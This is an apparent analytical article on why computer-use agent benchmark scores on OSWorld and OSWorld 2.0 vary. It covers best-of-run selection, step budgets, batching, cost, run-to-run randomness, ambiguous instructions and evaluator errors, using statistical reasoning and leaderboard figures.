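The neighbouring "Runs" column counts how many times the developers carried out the whole procedure, including any selection. It shows 1 for both ten-run entries, because the developers made ten attempts and selected from them only once. It shows 10 for the plain GPT-5 entry, whose score of 62.6% is an average over ten full runs with no selection.

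The column also doesn't cover every kind of selection. GTA1, an agent from Salesforce and two universities, generates several possible actions at each step and has a judge choose one. It scored 63.4% with GPT-5 and is correctly marked "No" because it makes only one run per task, but it uses more computation than an agent that takes the first action it generates.

### How much the best full run inflates a score

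Publishing the best full run is harder to defend. The agent's scores vary from one full run to the next, so the highest is partly due to luck. A user can pay for ten attempts and a judge to choose among them, but has no way to reproduce the luck in the developer's best run.

The size of the inflation follows from two numbers, the number of full runs, n, and the run-to-run standard deviation, s. Scores on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure each score by how many standard deviations, x, it lies above the agent's true average. For the best score to be at x, one of the n runs has to land there and the other n − 1 have to fall below it. Averaging x over all the possibilities gives the expected excess:

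expected excess = s × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single run falls below x. The table uses s = 1.5 points, the value in Yutori's copy for ten full runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5.

| Full runs | Expected excess of the best over the average | With s = 1.5 points | Equivalent number of tasks out of 361 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
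| 3 | 0.85s | 1.3 points | about 5 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 1.7 points | about 6 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 2.3 points | about 8 |

Adding 2.3 points to 62.6% gives the 64.9% at the start of the section. The inflation is much smaller than the gain from selection or pass@10 because the testers must take each full run as a whole. They can't combine a spreadsheet task that went well in one run with an email task that went well in another.

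It is still large enough to reorder a leaderboard. Suppose two developers have equally good agents and each makes five full runs. If one publishes the average and the other publishes the best, the second agent will appear 1.7 points better on average. Each extra run would make an average more precise, but it makes a published maximum more biased. A reader can subtract the expected excess if n and s are known, but can't tell from the published score alone that it needs correcting.

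The one reasonable excuse for dropping a low score is a technical failure, such as a network outage halfway through a full run, because the score then reflects the outage as well as the agent. Even then, it is better to repeat the affected tasks under a rule set in advance, because developers who look for technical problems only after a disappointing score will tend to find them.

Choosing among settings can introduce the same bias. Steel.dev, a website that collects published benchmark results, describes GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 as the maximum across effort levels, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. Reporting the best effort level is fairer than reporting a lucky run, because users can choose that level too. But if several levels perform about equally well, the highest score among them will still be partly due to luck.

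### Google's best of three

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new frontier model on October 13. Steel.dev lists the model's OSWorld 2.0 result as a 69.2% partial score on the tasks that work offline, and describes it as the "best of three single-attempt runs".

That description doesn't make clear whether Google took the highest of three full-run scores or the best of three results for each task. Google's earlier *Model Evaluation* (2026), published in May for Gemini 3.5 Flash, says that "single attempt" rules out majority voting and parallel computation. It reports an OSWorld-Verified score averaged over five runs "with a single attempt per run", so "run" there means a pass through the whole benchmark. If the same usage applies to Gemini 4 Argon, 69.2% is the best of three full runs. This is the more natural reading, but the wording on Steel.dev may not be Google's own.

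For Agent S3 with GPT-5, taking the best of four full runs would add about 1.5 points to the average, while taking the best of four attempts at each task added 12. Partial credit may change the size of that gap on OSWorld 2.0, but picking the best attempt at each task would still score at least as high as picking the best full run.

If Google did choose between full runs, the correction is probably small. Gemini 4 Argon's average would be about 67.9% if s is 1.5 points and about 66.7% if s is 3 points. The true s for this model and benchmark could be different. OSWorld 2.0 has fewer tasks than the original, which tends to increase s, and gives partial credit, which tends to reduce it.

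Google's figure is slightly below the 70.2% that OpenAI reports for Claude Opus 5 on the offline tasks, so correcting for the best of three would only widen Claude's lead. Anthropic's own figure, which Steel.dev lists as 70.6% averaged over five runs with one attempt each, is less directly comparable because it isn't limited to the offline tasks.

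## Step budgets and what counts as a step

When an agent reaches its step budget, the harness stops the run and the evaluator grades whatever state the computer is in. On a pass-or-fail task, an agent that needed two more clicks gets the same 0 as one that misunderstood the instruction. The score therefore depends on both what the agent can do and how many steps it needs.

Suppose that an agent with no limit would complete a task at step T, where T varies from run to run and is infinite if the agent never succeeds. Its score at a budget of B steps is then:

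score(B) = the average over tasks of the probability that T ≤ B

An agent's score therefore depends on the step budget, and a published score is the result for one budget. The score rises with the budget and levels off once the remaining failures are not caused by the step limit.

Which of two agents is better can depend on how many steps the user allows. In Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results, AutoGLM-OS, a small specialized model, beats the agent framework CoACT-1 by 46.9% to 39.8% at 15 steps, but CoACT-1 leads by 56.4% to 48.0% at 50 steps. AutoGLM-OS gained only about a point from the extra 35 steps, so it had nearly reached its limit by 15 steps. CoACT-1 improved slightly more, to 60.8% at 150 steps.

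If testers run a benchmark once with a large step budget and record the step at which each task's run ended, they can estimate the agent's score at any smaller budget. This costs less than a separate experiment for each budget, and it keeps chance differences between experiments from distorting the comparison. But it assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a tighter limit, which may be false if the prompt tells it how many steps it has.

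### From 15 steps to 100

The original OSWorld experiments allowed 15 steps, which was tight for some tasks. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, worked out by hand the fewest actions a person would need for each of the 369 tasks. The average was 2.8 for the image editor but 13.2 for spreadsheets. An agent that took one action per step could therefore make almost no mistakes if it was to finish a typical spreadsheet task within the limit, and some of these tasks probably need more than 15 actions.

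In October 2024, Anthropic tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the standard 15 steps and then with 50. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gives scores of 14.9% and 22%. The gain can't be attributed to the longer limit alone, because Anthropic also optimized the prompt for the second test. Still, the score on office tasks more than doubled, from 7.7% to 17.9%, which fits the high action counts for spreadsheets. The score on operating-system tasks fell from 54.2% to 41.7%, but with only 24 tasks, that is a drop from 13 successes to 10.

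Limits of 50 and 100 steps later became common. These OSWorld-Verified results, again from Yutori, come from one full run at each budget.

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 12 to 22 points at equal step budgets, but it scores slightly lower with 15 steps than Sonnet 4 does with 50.

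OpenAI's o3 was still gaining at 100 steps, so 23.0% may be well below what it could reach with more. The harness matters too. Jedi, which pairs o3 with a small model that finds where to click, scored 42.4%, 50.6% and 51.0% at the same three budgets, levelling off by 50 steps.

### Can a bigger budget lower the score?

Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by 2.5 points, or about nine tasks, when its budget doubled from 50 to 100 steps. With one run at each budget, the drop could easily be due to chance. If the model's run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points, as it is for Agent S3 with GPT-5, then the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. A gap of at least 2.5 points would appear about a quarter of the time even if the budget made no difference.

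The rest of the leaderboard supports this explanation. It lists twelve single models at 15, 50 and 100 steps. All twelve improved between 15 and 50 steps, but five scored lower at 100 than at 50. If the extra steps made little difference to most of these models, chance alone would produce about that many drops.

OpenCUA-7B's fall from 28.2% to 26.6% is harder to dismiss than the other four. Both figures are averages over three full runs, with standard deviations of about half a point, so the fall is roughly four times the standard error of the difference. However, three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and this is the most striking of twelve comparisons.

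A higher step limit can cause a real drop in score, because the evaluator grades only the final state. An agent may have the right result at step 40, fail to notice, and spoil it at step 80. A 50-step limit would have stopped the agent before it did so. The formula above doesn't cover this case, since it applies only to agents that stop when they succeed.

### How a 26-point lead disappeared

On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the step budget can matter more than the choice of model. The partial scores below come from Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), which combines the official results with others. The scores for Navigator n2, Yutori's own model, are self-reported.

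| Model | Tool calls per step | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |
| Navigator n2 | Several | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |

GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 26.4 points at 150 steps and by 0.4 points at 500. The *OSWorld 2.0* paper gives the same 500-step scores for both models. On binary completion at 500 steps, Opus is ahead by one task, 13.9% to 13.0%.

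Much of the early lead probably comes from the tool settings in the second column. A *tool call* is a single request to the computer, such as a click. GPT-5.5 could make several tool calls in one step, while Opus could make only one. At the 500-step limit, GPT-5.5 averaged 95 steps per task and Opus 318. A 150-step limit would therefore stop a typical Opus run less than halfway through.

With a 500-step budget, Opus 4.7 scored about the same (48.9%) when it made several tool calls per step, but it averaged only 161 steps. The gap would probably have been much smaller if the testers had also used several calls per step with a 150-step budget.

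According to *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 relies mainly on code, application interfaces and direct file edits, which can do in one step what takes many clicks. Opus 4.7 divides its effort more evenly between these methods and the graphical interface.

GPT-5.5 also rarely runs out of steps. A review of one run per task, labelled by a model and checked by people, found that step or time limits seriously held back GPT-5.5 on only one of 108 tasks, compared with 26 for Opus 4.7. On 90 tasks, GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly declared success, which a larger budget can't fix.

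Partial credit makes these curves smoother than curves for binary completion, because points scored before a run hits the step limit still count. For GPT-5.5, though, even binary completion stays near 14% at all three budgets.

The ranking of Navigator n2 and GPT-5.5 also changes with the step budget. Navigator n2 trails by about a point at 150 steps and leads by 12.5 points at 300. Newer models are harder to compare because the five highest entries in Yutori's list have results only at 500 steps and don't give a tool setting.

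### Several actions in one step

To fill in a search box, an agent has to click on the box, type some text and press Enter. It can do this in three steps, looking at a new screenshot after each action, or it can send all three actions together, which is called *batching*.

An agent can batch several actions into one step when it can plan them all from one screenshot. Abhyankar and colleagues grouped the actions in their hand-made sequences this way. Grouping cut the average spreadsheet task from 13.2 steps to 4.5, because the cells stay in place while the agent works. It cut the average browser task only from 5.8 to 4.3, because a click often opens a new page. If something unexpected, such as a pop-up window, appears partway through a batch, the remaining clicks may land in the wrong place.

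*OSWorld 2.0* tested two Claude models with and without batching, with a limit of 500 steps. GPT-5.5 always batches.

| Model | Batching | Partial score | Binary completion | Steps per task | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 54.8% | 20.6% | 103 | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 49.3% | 18.5% | 191 | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 48.9% | 18.2% | 161 | 597 | $34 |
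| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 49.1% | 13.9% | 318 | 318 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 49.5% | 13.0% | 95 | 150 | $26 |

With batching, Opus 4.8 used about half as many steps but made two and a half times as many tool calls, and its partial score rose by 5.5 points. It may have benefited from doing more work overall. Having more room under the step limit probably isn't the main reason for the gain, because without batching it averaged only 191 of its 500 steps.

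The results for Opus 4.7 are less clear. Batching raised its binary completion by more than four points but left its partial score almost unchanged.

On short tasks with a generous step limit, batching several actions into one response may save time without changing the score. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to represent the full set. The model scored 91.6% with and without batching, but restricting it to one action per response raised the average time per task from 127 to 183 seconds.

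When a model batches its actions, testers can define a step in several ways. Aggarwal and colleagues count model responses, batches and individual actions separately, because one response can contain several batches. At its highest effort setting, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 26 responses, 70 batches and 146 actions per task. A 100-step limit would be ample if each response counted as a step, but would stop a typical run if each action did.

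The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard lists a maximum number of steps for every result but not whether the agent batches several actions into one step. It shows GBOX Agent at 64.2% with a limit of 15 steps, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a limit of 100. GBOX Agent may be very efficient, or it may batch many actions into each step.

The same problem affects comparisons with people. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of an interface, measures how often agents succeed in no more steps than a human. Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of the tasks using the Browser-Use harness, but only 56.1% within the human step count. Even the lower figure overstates the agent's efficiency, because a single Browser-Use step can contain up to four actions.

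### What tokens, time and money add

Two runs with the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. In the table above, Claude Opus 4.8 with batching and GPT-5.5 used a similar number of steps, 103 and 95. But Opus generated about 224,000 output tokens (small pieces of text) per task, six times as many as GPT-5.5, and cost almost three times as much.

The time a step takes also varies within a run. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks and found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. At each step, the harness sends the model the history of all previous steps, so the input keeps getting longer.

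If step number i costs a + bi, where b is the cost of reading one more step of history, then a run of n steps costs:

an + bn(n + 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of n, so doubling the length of a long run roughly quadruples the computation needed to reread its history. A harness can avoid this by keeping only recent steps or a compressed summary, though the agent may then lose important information. Caching also reduces the computation by letting the model reuse earlier results.

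The amount of work per step also depends on the harness. Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long, mainly because it generates and judges four candidate plans at each step. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took up only about 1% of GTA1's time and 3% of Agent S2's.

Abhyankar and colleagues give GTA1's average cost as $2.43 per task, but the token costs they list for all 39 tasks total about $307, or $7.87 per task. Input tokens account for more than two-thirds of that total, so counting only output tokens can leave out most of the expense.

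More recent agents are much faster. The results below, from Aggarwal and colleagues, are averages over their 50 OSWorld tasks. A step here is one batch of actions.

| Model and effort level | Score | Steps | Output tokens | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 7.1 | 2,060 | 127 s | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 16.6 | 1,564 | 127 s | $0.11 |
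| Claude Opus 5, high | 91.6% | 19.9 | 3,735 | 136 s | $0.66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 27.2 | 5,365 | 250 s | $0.22 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 11.7 | 10,435 | 444 s | $0.50 |

The first four have identical scores but rank differently on steps, time and cost. GPT-6 Astra uses less than half as many steps as Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort, takes the same time and costs more than six times as much. Kimi K3 uses fewer steps than either version of Gemini but is the slowest of the five. A tight step budget would favour GPT-6 Astra, while a tight spending limit would favour Gemini.

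A step budget also favours agents that think for longer before they act. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised the effort level of Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium, it generated more than twice as many tokens per task but made fewer failed attempts. At low effort, for example, it kept trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations. Having fewer failed attempts cut its time from 492 seconds to 268, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%.

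Figures for an agent's running time and cost can become outdated even if the agent stays the same, because response times depend on how busy the provider's servers are, and prices change.

Time also depends on the test environment. OSWorld normally waits two seconds after an action before taking a screenshot. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster system that returns screenshots within milliseconds, but GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99 seconds. Some screenshots showed the screen before the application had responded, so the agent had to look again, and its average step count rose from 5.9 to 8.2.

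Abhyankar and colleagues tried to combine success and speed in a single number, the Weighted Efficiency Score. It gives a successful run credit equal to the human step count divided by the agent's, and a failed run gets nothing. The average credit over all tasks is then multiplied by a penalty for long failures:

1 − (average length of failed runs ÷ step budget)

This makes the result depend on the budget even when the agent's behaviour doesn't change. If failed runs end on their own after an average of 40 steps and never reach the limit, increasing the budget from 50 to 100 steps raises the multiplier from 0.2 to 0.6 and triples the agent's efficiency score.

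The paper's best-known claim, that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary, also comes from this score. The two figures are the best agent's ordinary success rate, 41.4%, divided by its efficiency scores of 15.6% and 9.6%. These ratios include the penalty for failures, so they aren't direct comparisons of step counts.

### One long run or several short ones

A user who can afford 100 steps could give an agent one run of 100 or two separate runs of 50. Let F(B) be the chance that the agent completes a particular task within B steps. Under the same assumptions as pass@k, k short runs succeed with probability:

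1 − (1 − F(B))ᵏ

Let F(n) be the probability that a run succeeds within n steps. One run of kB steps succeeds with probability F(kB), while at least one of k independent runs of B steps succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − F(B))^k. These probabilities are equal if an unfinished run has the same chance of success at every step. Otherwise, whether one long run or k shorter runs is the better choice depends on why runs fail.

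If a task needs at least 60 steps, only a run longer than 50 steps can succeed, so splitting the budget into two runs of 50 always fails. But another task might take the agent only 30 steps, except that half the time it makes an early mistake from which it never recovers. One long run then succeeds 50% of the time, while at least one of two short runs succeeds 75% of the time.

Abhyankar and colleagues found that, in tasks GTA1 failed after more than 50 steps, 66% of the steps were in loops caused by clicking in the wrong place. While trying to make Bing the default search engine, GTA1 wasted 72 of its 100 steps this way. One loop took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. A fresh start might have helped, although GTA1 escaped from 54% of its loops without one.

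Raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's budget from 50 to 100 steps added 4.8 points to its OSWorld-Verified score. The gain from a second 50-step run instead would depend on how often the model gets the same result when it repeats a task, which the leaderboard doesn't show.

Agent S3 with GPT-5 is a useful guide because its average of 57.6% is close to Claude's 58.1% at 50 steps. Its pass^3 of 45.4% implies that a second run would add between 6 and 12 points if a judge always picked the better run. (Pass^2 must lie between pass^3 and the midpoint of pass^3 and the average, and pass@2 exceeds the average by as much as pass^2 falls below it.) If the judge achieved a little over two-fifths of that gain, as Behavior Judge did with ten runs, the second run would add roughly 3 to 5 points. Two short runs would probably score higher with a perfect judge, but the two options look about equal with a realistic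 one.

On OSWorld 2.0, longer runs more clearly help agents that take one action at a time. Claude Opus 4.7's partial score rose from 20.3% to 49.1% as its limit increased from 150 to 500 steps, and restarting it every 150 steps would discard its progress. Every task that would take a skilled person more than two hours averaged at least 150 steps across the tested agents. GPT-5.5, by contrast, usually stops on its own. It gained nothing between 300 and 500 steps, so a second attempt is a better use of the remaining budget.

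These are estimates, because neither leaderboard compares long and short runs directly. Abhyankar and colleagues measured loops but didn't test whether restarting would have helped. The runs behind the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard could test this directly on desktop tasks. OpenCUA-7B and OpenCUA-32B each have three full runs at 15 steps and three at 50. Researchers could compare pass@3 for the 15-step runs, which use up to 45 steps per task in total, with the average score for the 50-step runs. They would need the result of every run on every task, but the leaderboard gives only averages and standard deviations.

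The same total number of steps can also take different amounts of time. If the time per step rises steadily over a 50-step run until the last step takes three times as long as the first, the run will take about a third longer than two 25-step runs done one after the other. Running the two shorter runs in parallel would save even more time.

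## Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

An agent that repeats an OSWorld task gets the same instruction and starts from the same saved snapshot, yet its result often changes. *GUI-HARVEST* (Yang, Qu et al., 2026) ran six models three times on each of the 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks. Depending on the model, 11.8% to 20.4% of the tasks had at least one run that scored zero and another that scored higher.

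The newest models seem steadier. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on their 50 OSWorld tasks with fast screenshots, it fully solved 40 tasks in every run, five in some runs and five in none.

The causes include randomness in the model, details on the screen, vague instructions, slow software and faulty evaluators. Some of these make results vary from run to run, but others produce the same wrong result every time, which averaging over more runs doesn't fix.

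### How a small difference grows

A long task gives the agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 12 checkpoints and an agent passes each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of passing all 12 is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so the agent would fail almost half its runs even though it rarely fails any one checkpoint.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to explain why agents rarely finish long office jobs. The benchmark has 106 tasks across 23 web applications and gives partial credit. In one task, the agent has to approve an expense claim in a personnel system, record a bill and a payment in accounting software, and log the work in a customer database. Three models each attempted this task three times.

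| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Judging by run 1 alone, Qwen is far better than Gemini. Judging by run 3 alone, it is far worse.

On another task, about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three runs. In the best run it failed only the part that used an event-booking application. In the 6-point run it stalled after the personnel records.

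Shi and colleagues attribute these swings to early decisions, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough left to finish the job. Starting every run from an identical state, as Shi and colleagues did, does not control how quickly each page loads afterwards, so it does not justify their ruling out the environment as a cause.

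These two tasks are also extreme examples. Across the whole benchmark, taking the best of three runs at each task raised four models' scores by roughly 8 points over a single run.

### Random choice of words

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, whose reliability study supplied the pass@10 and pass^10 figures given earlier, made the most thorough attempt to separate the causes. They ran OSWorld tasks three times under normal conditions and three times after a controlled change, then compared pass^3 between the two conditions.

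Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues first targeted randomness in the model's output, which the sampling temperature controls. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token. Small rounding differences can still change the result, because a server processes requests in groups and the size of the group can affect the arithmetic. The researchers used a method that removes this effect too.

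A further test kept the temperature at 0 and also held the plan constant. The model wrote a list of steps from the instruction and the first screenshot, and the agent followed that list in every run. The table shows pass^3.

| Model | Normal sampling | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0 and a fixed plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Agent S3 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
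| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Setting the temperature to 0 improved the results of two models but worsened those of the third, Qwen. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt to small changes in what it sees. That could explain Qwen's decline, but not why the other two improved.

The fixed plan made little difference to OpenCUA, undid most of UI-TARS's gain and returned Qwen to its starting level. A plan written before the agent interacts with the software may be wrong, and an agent that sticks to it will repeat the mistake in every run.

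Even at temperature 0, the three runs didn't match. OpenCUA averaged 25.9% with a pass^3 of 18.0%, and the two scores would have been equal if every run had repeated exactly. The remaining variation probably comes from the computer. If a page loads half a second later, the screenshot is different, and even a model with no randomness may respond differently.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also found that, over ten repeats per agent, temperature 0 never reduced the run-to-run spread of the total score. For one Qwen agent, the spread rose from 0.7% to 1.2%.

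The models in the table are all small and open. GPT-5's interface requires a temperature of 1, so the experiment can't show how much of a frontier model's inconsistency comes from sampling.

### Changes to wallpaper and icons

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made two altered versions of the OSWorld desktop to test how sensitive agents are to the screen's appearance. They doubled the cursor's size in one and shrank it in the other, moved the dock from the left to the bottom or the right, and changed the icons and time zone. One version also had new wallpaper.

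They compared three runs on the normal desktop with a mixed set containing one normal run and one run on each altered desktop.

| Model | Average, normal | Average, mixed | Pass^3, normal | Pass^3, mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Claude's pass^3 fell by 5.5 points, or 20 tasks. GPT-5's smaller decline could be due to chance. Kimi's score hardly changed, perhaps because its results already varied a lot on the normal desktop.

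The averages understate the effect, because a third of the mixed set comes from the normal desktop. If Claude scored its usual 70.2% there, it averaged about 66.2% on the altered desktops, 4 points lower.

The experiment can't show which change mattered, since all of them happened together. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call them all cosmetic, but a new time zone could affect a booking task that depends on today's date.

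Larger changes can have much larger effects. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduced six simple applications, such as a calendar and a shop, whose appearance and content can be changed. The study ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on 15 easy tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. Results were fairly stable within one version of the applications. Across versions, the success rates of many agents varied by more than 50%, and the small model Kimi-VL-3B ranged from 63% to 4%.

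Some of those versions had a dark theme or a hard-to-read font. Others contained German text, misleading descriptions or text designed to distract the agent, so the swings come from changes in content as well as appearance.

OSWorld restores the same desktop before every run, so its repeated runs don't measure how an agent copes with changes to the desktop, such as different icons or a larger cursor. An agent that completes a task ten times out of ten on OSWorld's desktop may be less dependable on a user's own computer.

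### Vague instructions

If an instruction has two reasonable meanings, an agent may choose one in the first run and the other in the second. For example, an instruction to "add a note" to a slide could mean a comment or speaker notes, but OSWorld's evaluator accepts only speaker notes.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the OSWorld instructions to remove such ambiguities. They gave it the original instruction, a screenshot and the evaluator's code, and it added details that the evaluator checked but the instruction left out. They then compared runs with the old and new wording and corrected 25 of the 361 rewrites by hand. Twenty had made the task impossible and five had made it too easy, for instance by giving the web address that the agent was supposed to find.

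They also tested two kinds of retry with the original instructions. In a bare retry, the agent learned only that it had failed and should try again. In a retry with feedback, a language model playing the user explained in a few sentences what was wrong. The agent could retry up to five times in each run. The table again shows pass^3.

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Bare retry | Retry with feedback |
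| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude did about as well in one attempt with a clear instruction as in up to six attempts with a vague one. Kimi gained much more from retrying, and with feedback it caught up with GPT-5.

Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's pass^3 by 12 points and its average by 10.5 points, from 57.6% to 68.1%. The gap between the average and pass^3, which reflects inconsistency, shrank only from 12.2 to 10.5 points. So most of the improvement in pass^3 came from completing more tasks rather than from more consistent results. Claude's gap fell from 9.0 to 5.8 points, while Kimi's grew from 15.1 to 17.3.

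These gains are hard to apply to ordinary users because the instructions were rewritten with access to the evaluator's code. One original instruction asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but the evaluator accepts only a document with exactly three entries. The rewritten instruction asks for three, and the success rate rose from 0/3 to 3/3. The original instruction was clear, so the rewrite compensated for a faulty evaluator.

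The feedback has the same problem. One simulated user asked Claude to turn off "Dim screen when inactive". Claude did, but the evaluator checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as inactive. The simulated user then named that setting. A real user would probably have been happy with the first attempt.

Both kinds of retry also depend on a signal from the evaluator that the agent has failed, so they are closer to pass@k than to an ordinary single run. However, a user who notices mistakes immediately could provide the same signal.

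### Changing plans

An agent may also take a different route each time, and some routes are more likely to fail than others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested whether lessons from earlier runs would make an agent more consistent.

The researchers first ran each task several times with the clarified instructions. A modified version of Behavior Judge, their system for comparing runs, reviewed the runs along with the evaluator's results and wrote a list of things to do, things to avoid and a step-by-step plan. The agent received this advice in the next set of runs, and the judge then revised it for another set. The agent got no advice for tasks it had completed successfully every time.

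| Model | Pass^3 without advice | With advice | With revised advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 improved in both rounds and Kimi in the first. Their gains suggest that the choice of route causes some of the inconsistency, though the advice may also have helped them do tasks they couldn't do before.

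Claude got worse. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that the judge gave it poor advice, because Claude often works by running code and the judge has trouble detecting changes that don't appear on screen.

The design allows another explanation. The advice probably came from the same three runs that produced the starting score. If so, Claude had received no advice on any of the tasks it stopped completing reliably, and bad advice can't have directly caused those losses. It could only have kept Claude from improving enough on other tasks to make up for them.

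### Slow programs, changed websites and captchas

Some failures have little to do with the agent's decisions. When XLANG Lab repaired OSWorld in 2025, it found tasks whose outcome depended on how fast a program opened. LibreOffice, the office suite in many of the tasks, could take a minute to start on a new cloud machine because the machine was still loading its disk.

This can cause a *race condition*, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. In the cursor-positioning task described earlier, if the document opened too late, the agent started from the wrong place and could fail without making a mistake. XLANG Lab changed the set-up to wait for the file to open, and adjusted the pauses between actions for different types of machine.

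Timing can also mislead an agent. In a test by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window, but the next screenshot didn't show it. It appeared in another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, although the agent had done nothing in between. An agent that didn't wait might have repeated the command or started typing in the wrong place. Yang and colleagues list similar causes of variation, including slow rendering, unfinished loading, leftover dialog boxes and keystrokes that go to the wrong window.

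Websites are even less predictable. XLANG Lab found sites that blocked the agent's IP address or showed it a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Other sites had changed since the researchers wrote the tasks. For example, speedtest.net, which measures internet speed, had removed the download option that one task required. Some booking tasks also stopped working once their dates had passed.

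The team routed some traffic through other addresses, replaced some heavily protected sites with similar ones and extended booking periods from four months to more than eight. It also marked the tasks most likely to change again. These fixes reduce the problem, but it will remain as long as tasks use live websites.

Such a fault affects the results differently depending on when the testers run the agent. If a site blocks every second visit, results will vary within an afternoon. If a site is redesigned, the agent may fail the same way in every run until someone fixes the task, and a score from before the redesign will then look better even if the agent was no better.

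### Correct work that the evaluator rejects

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had graded as failures. Two language models read each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which the models agreed.

They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs, the evaluator had rejected acceptable work, and in another 4.7%, the task was broken. The evidence was unclear in 3.3%.

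For OSWorld-Verified, 10 of the 57 failure verdicts (17.5%) were wrong. In eight cases, the agent had found a valid solution that the evaluator didn't recognize. The other two were broken tasks. One OSWorld task, for example, requires the agent to display the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery.

The eight valid solutions are 14% of the 57 audited OSWorld failures. If the same rate applied to an agent that scores 60%, correcting those verdicts would add 5.6 points to its score (14% of the 40% it failed). But with only 57 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%.

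The share of verdicts judged wrong also depends on the reviewer. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, one human group put it at 20.2%, the other at 13.5%, and Claude Sonnet at 7.7%. Without screenshots, each model changed 12 or 13 of its own judgments and found fewer cases of rejected work.

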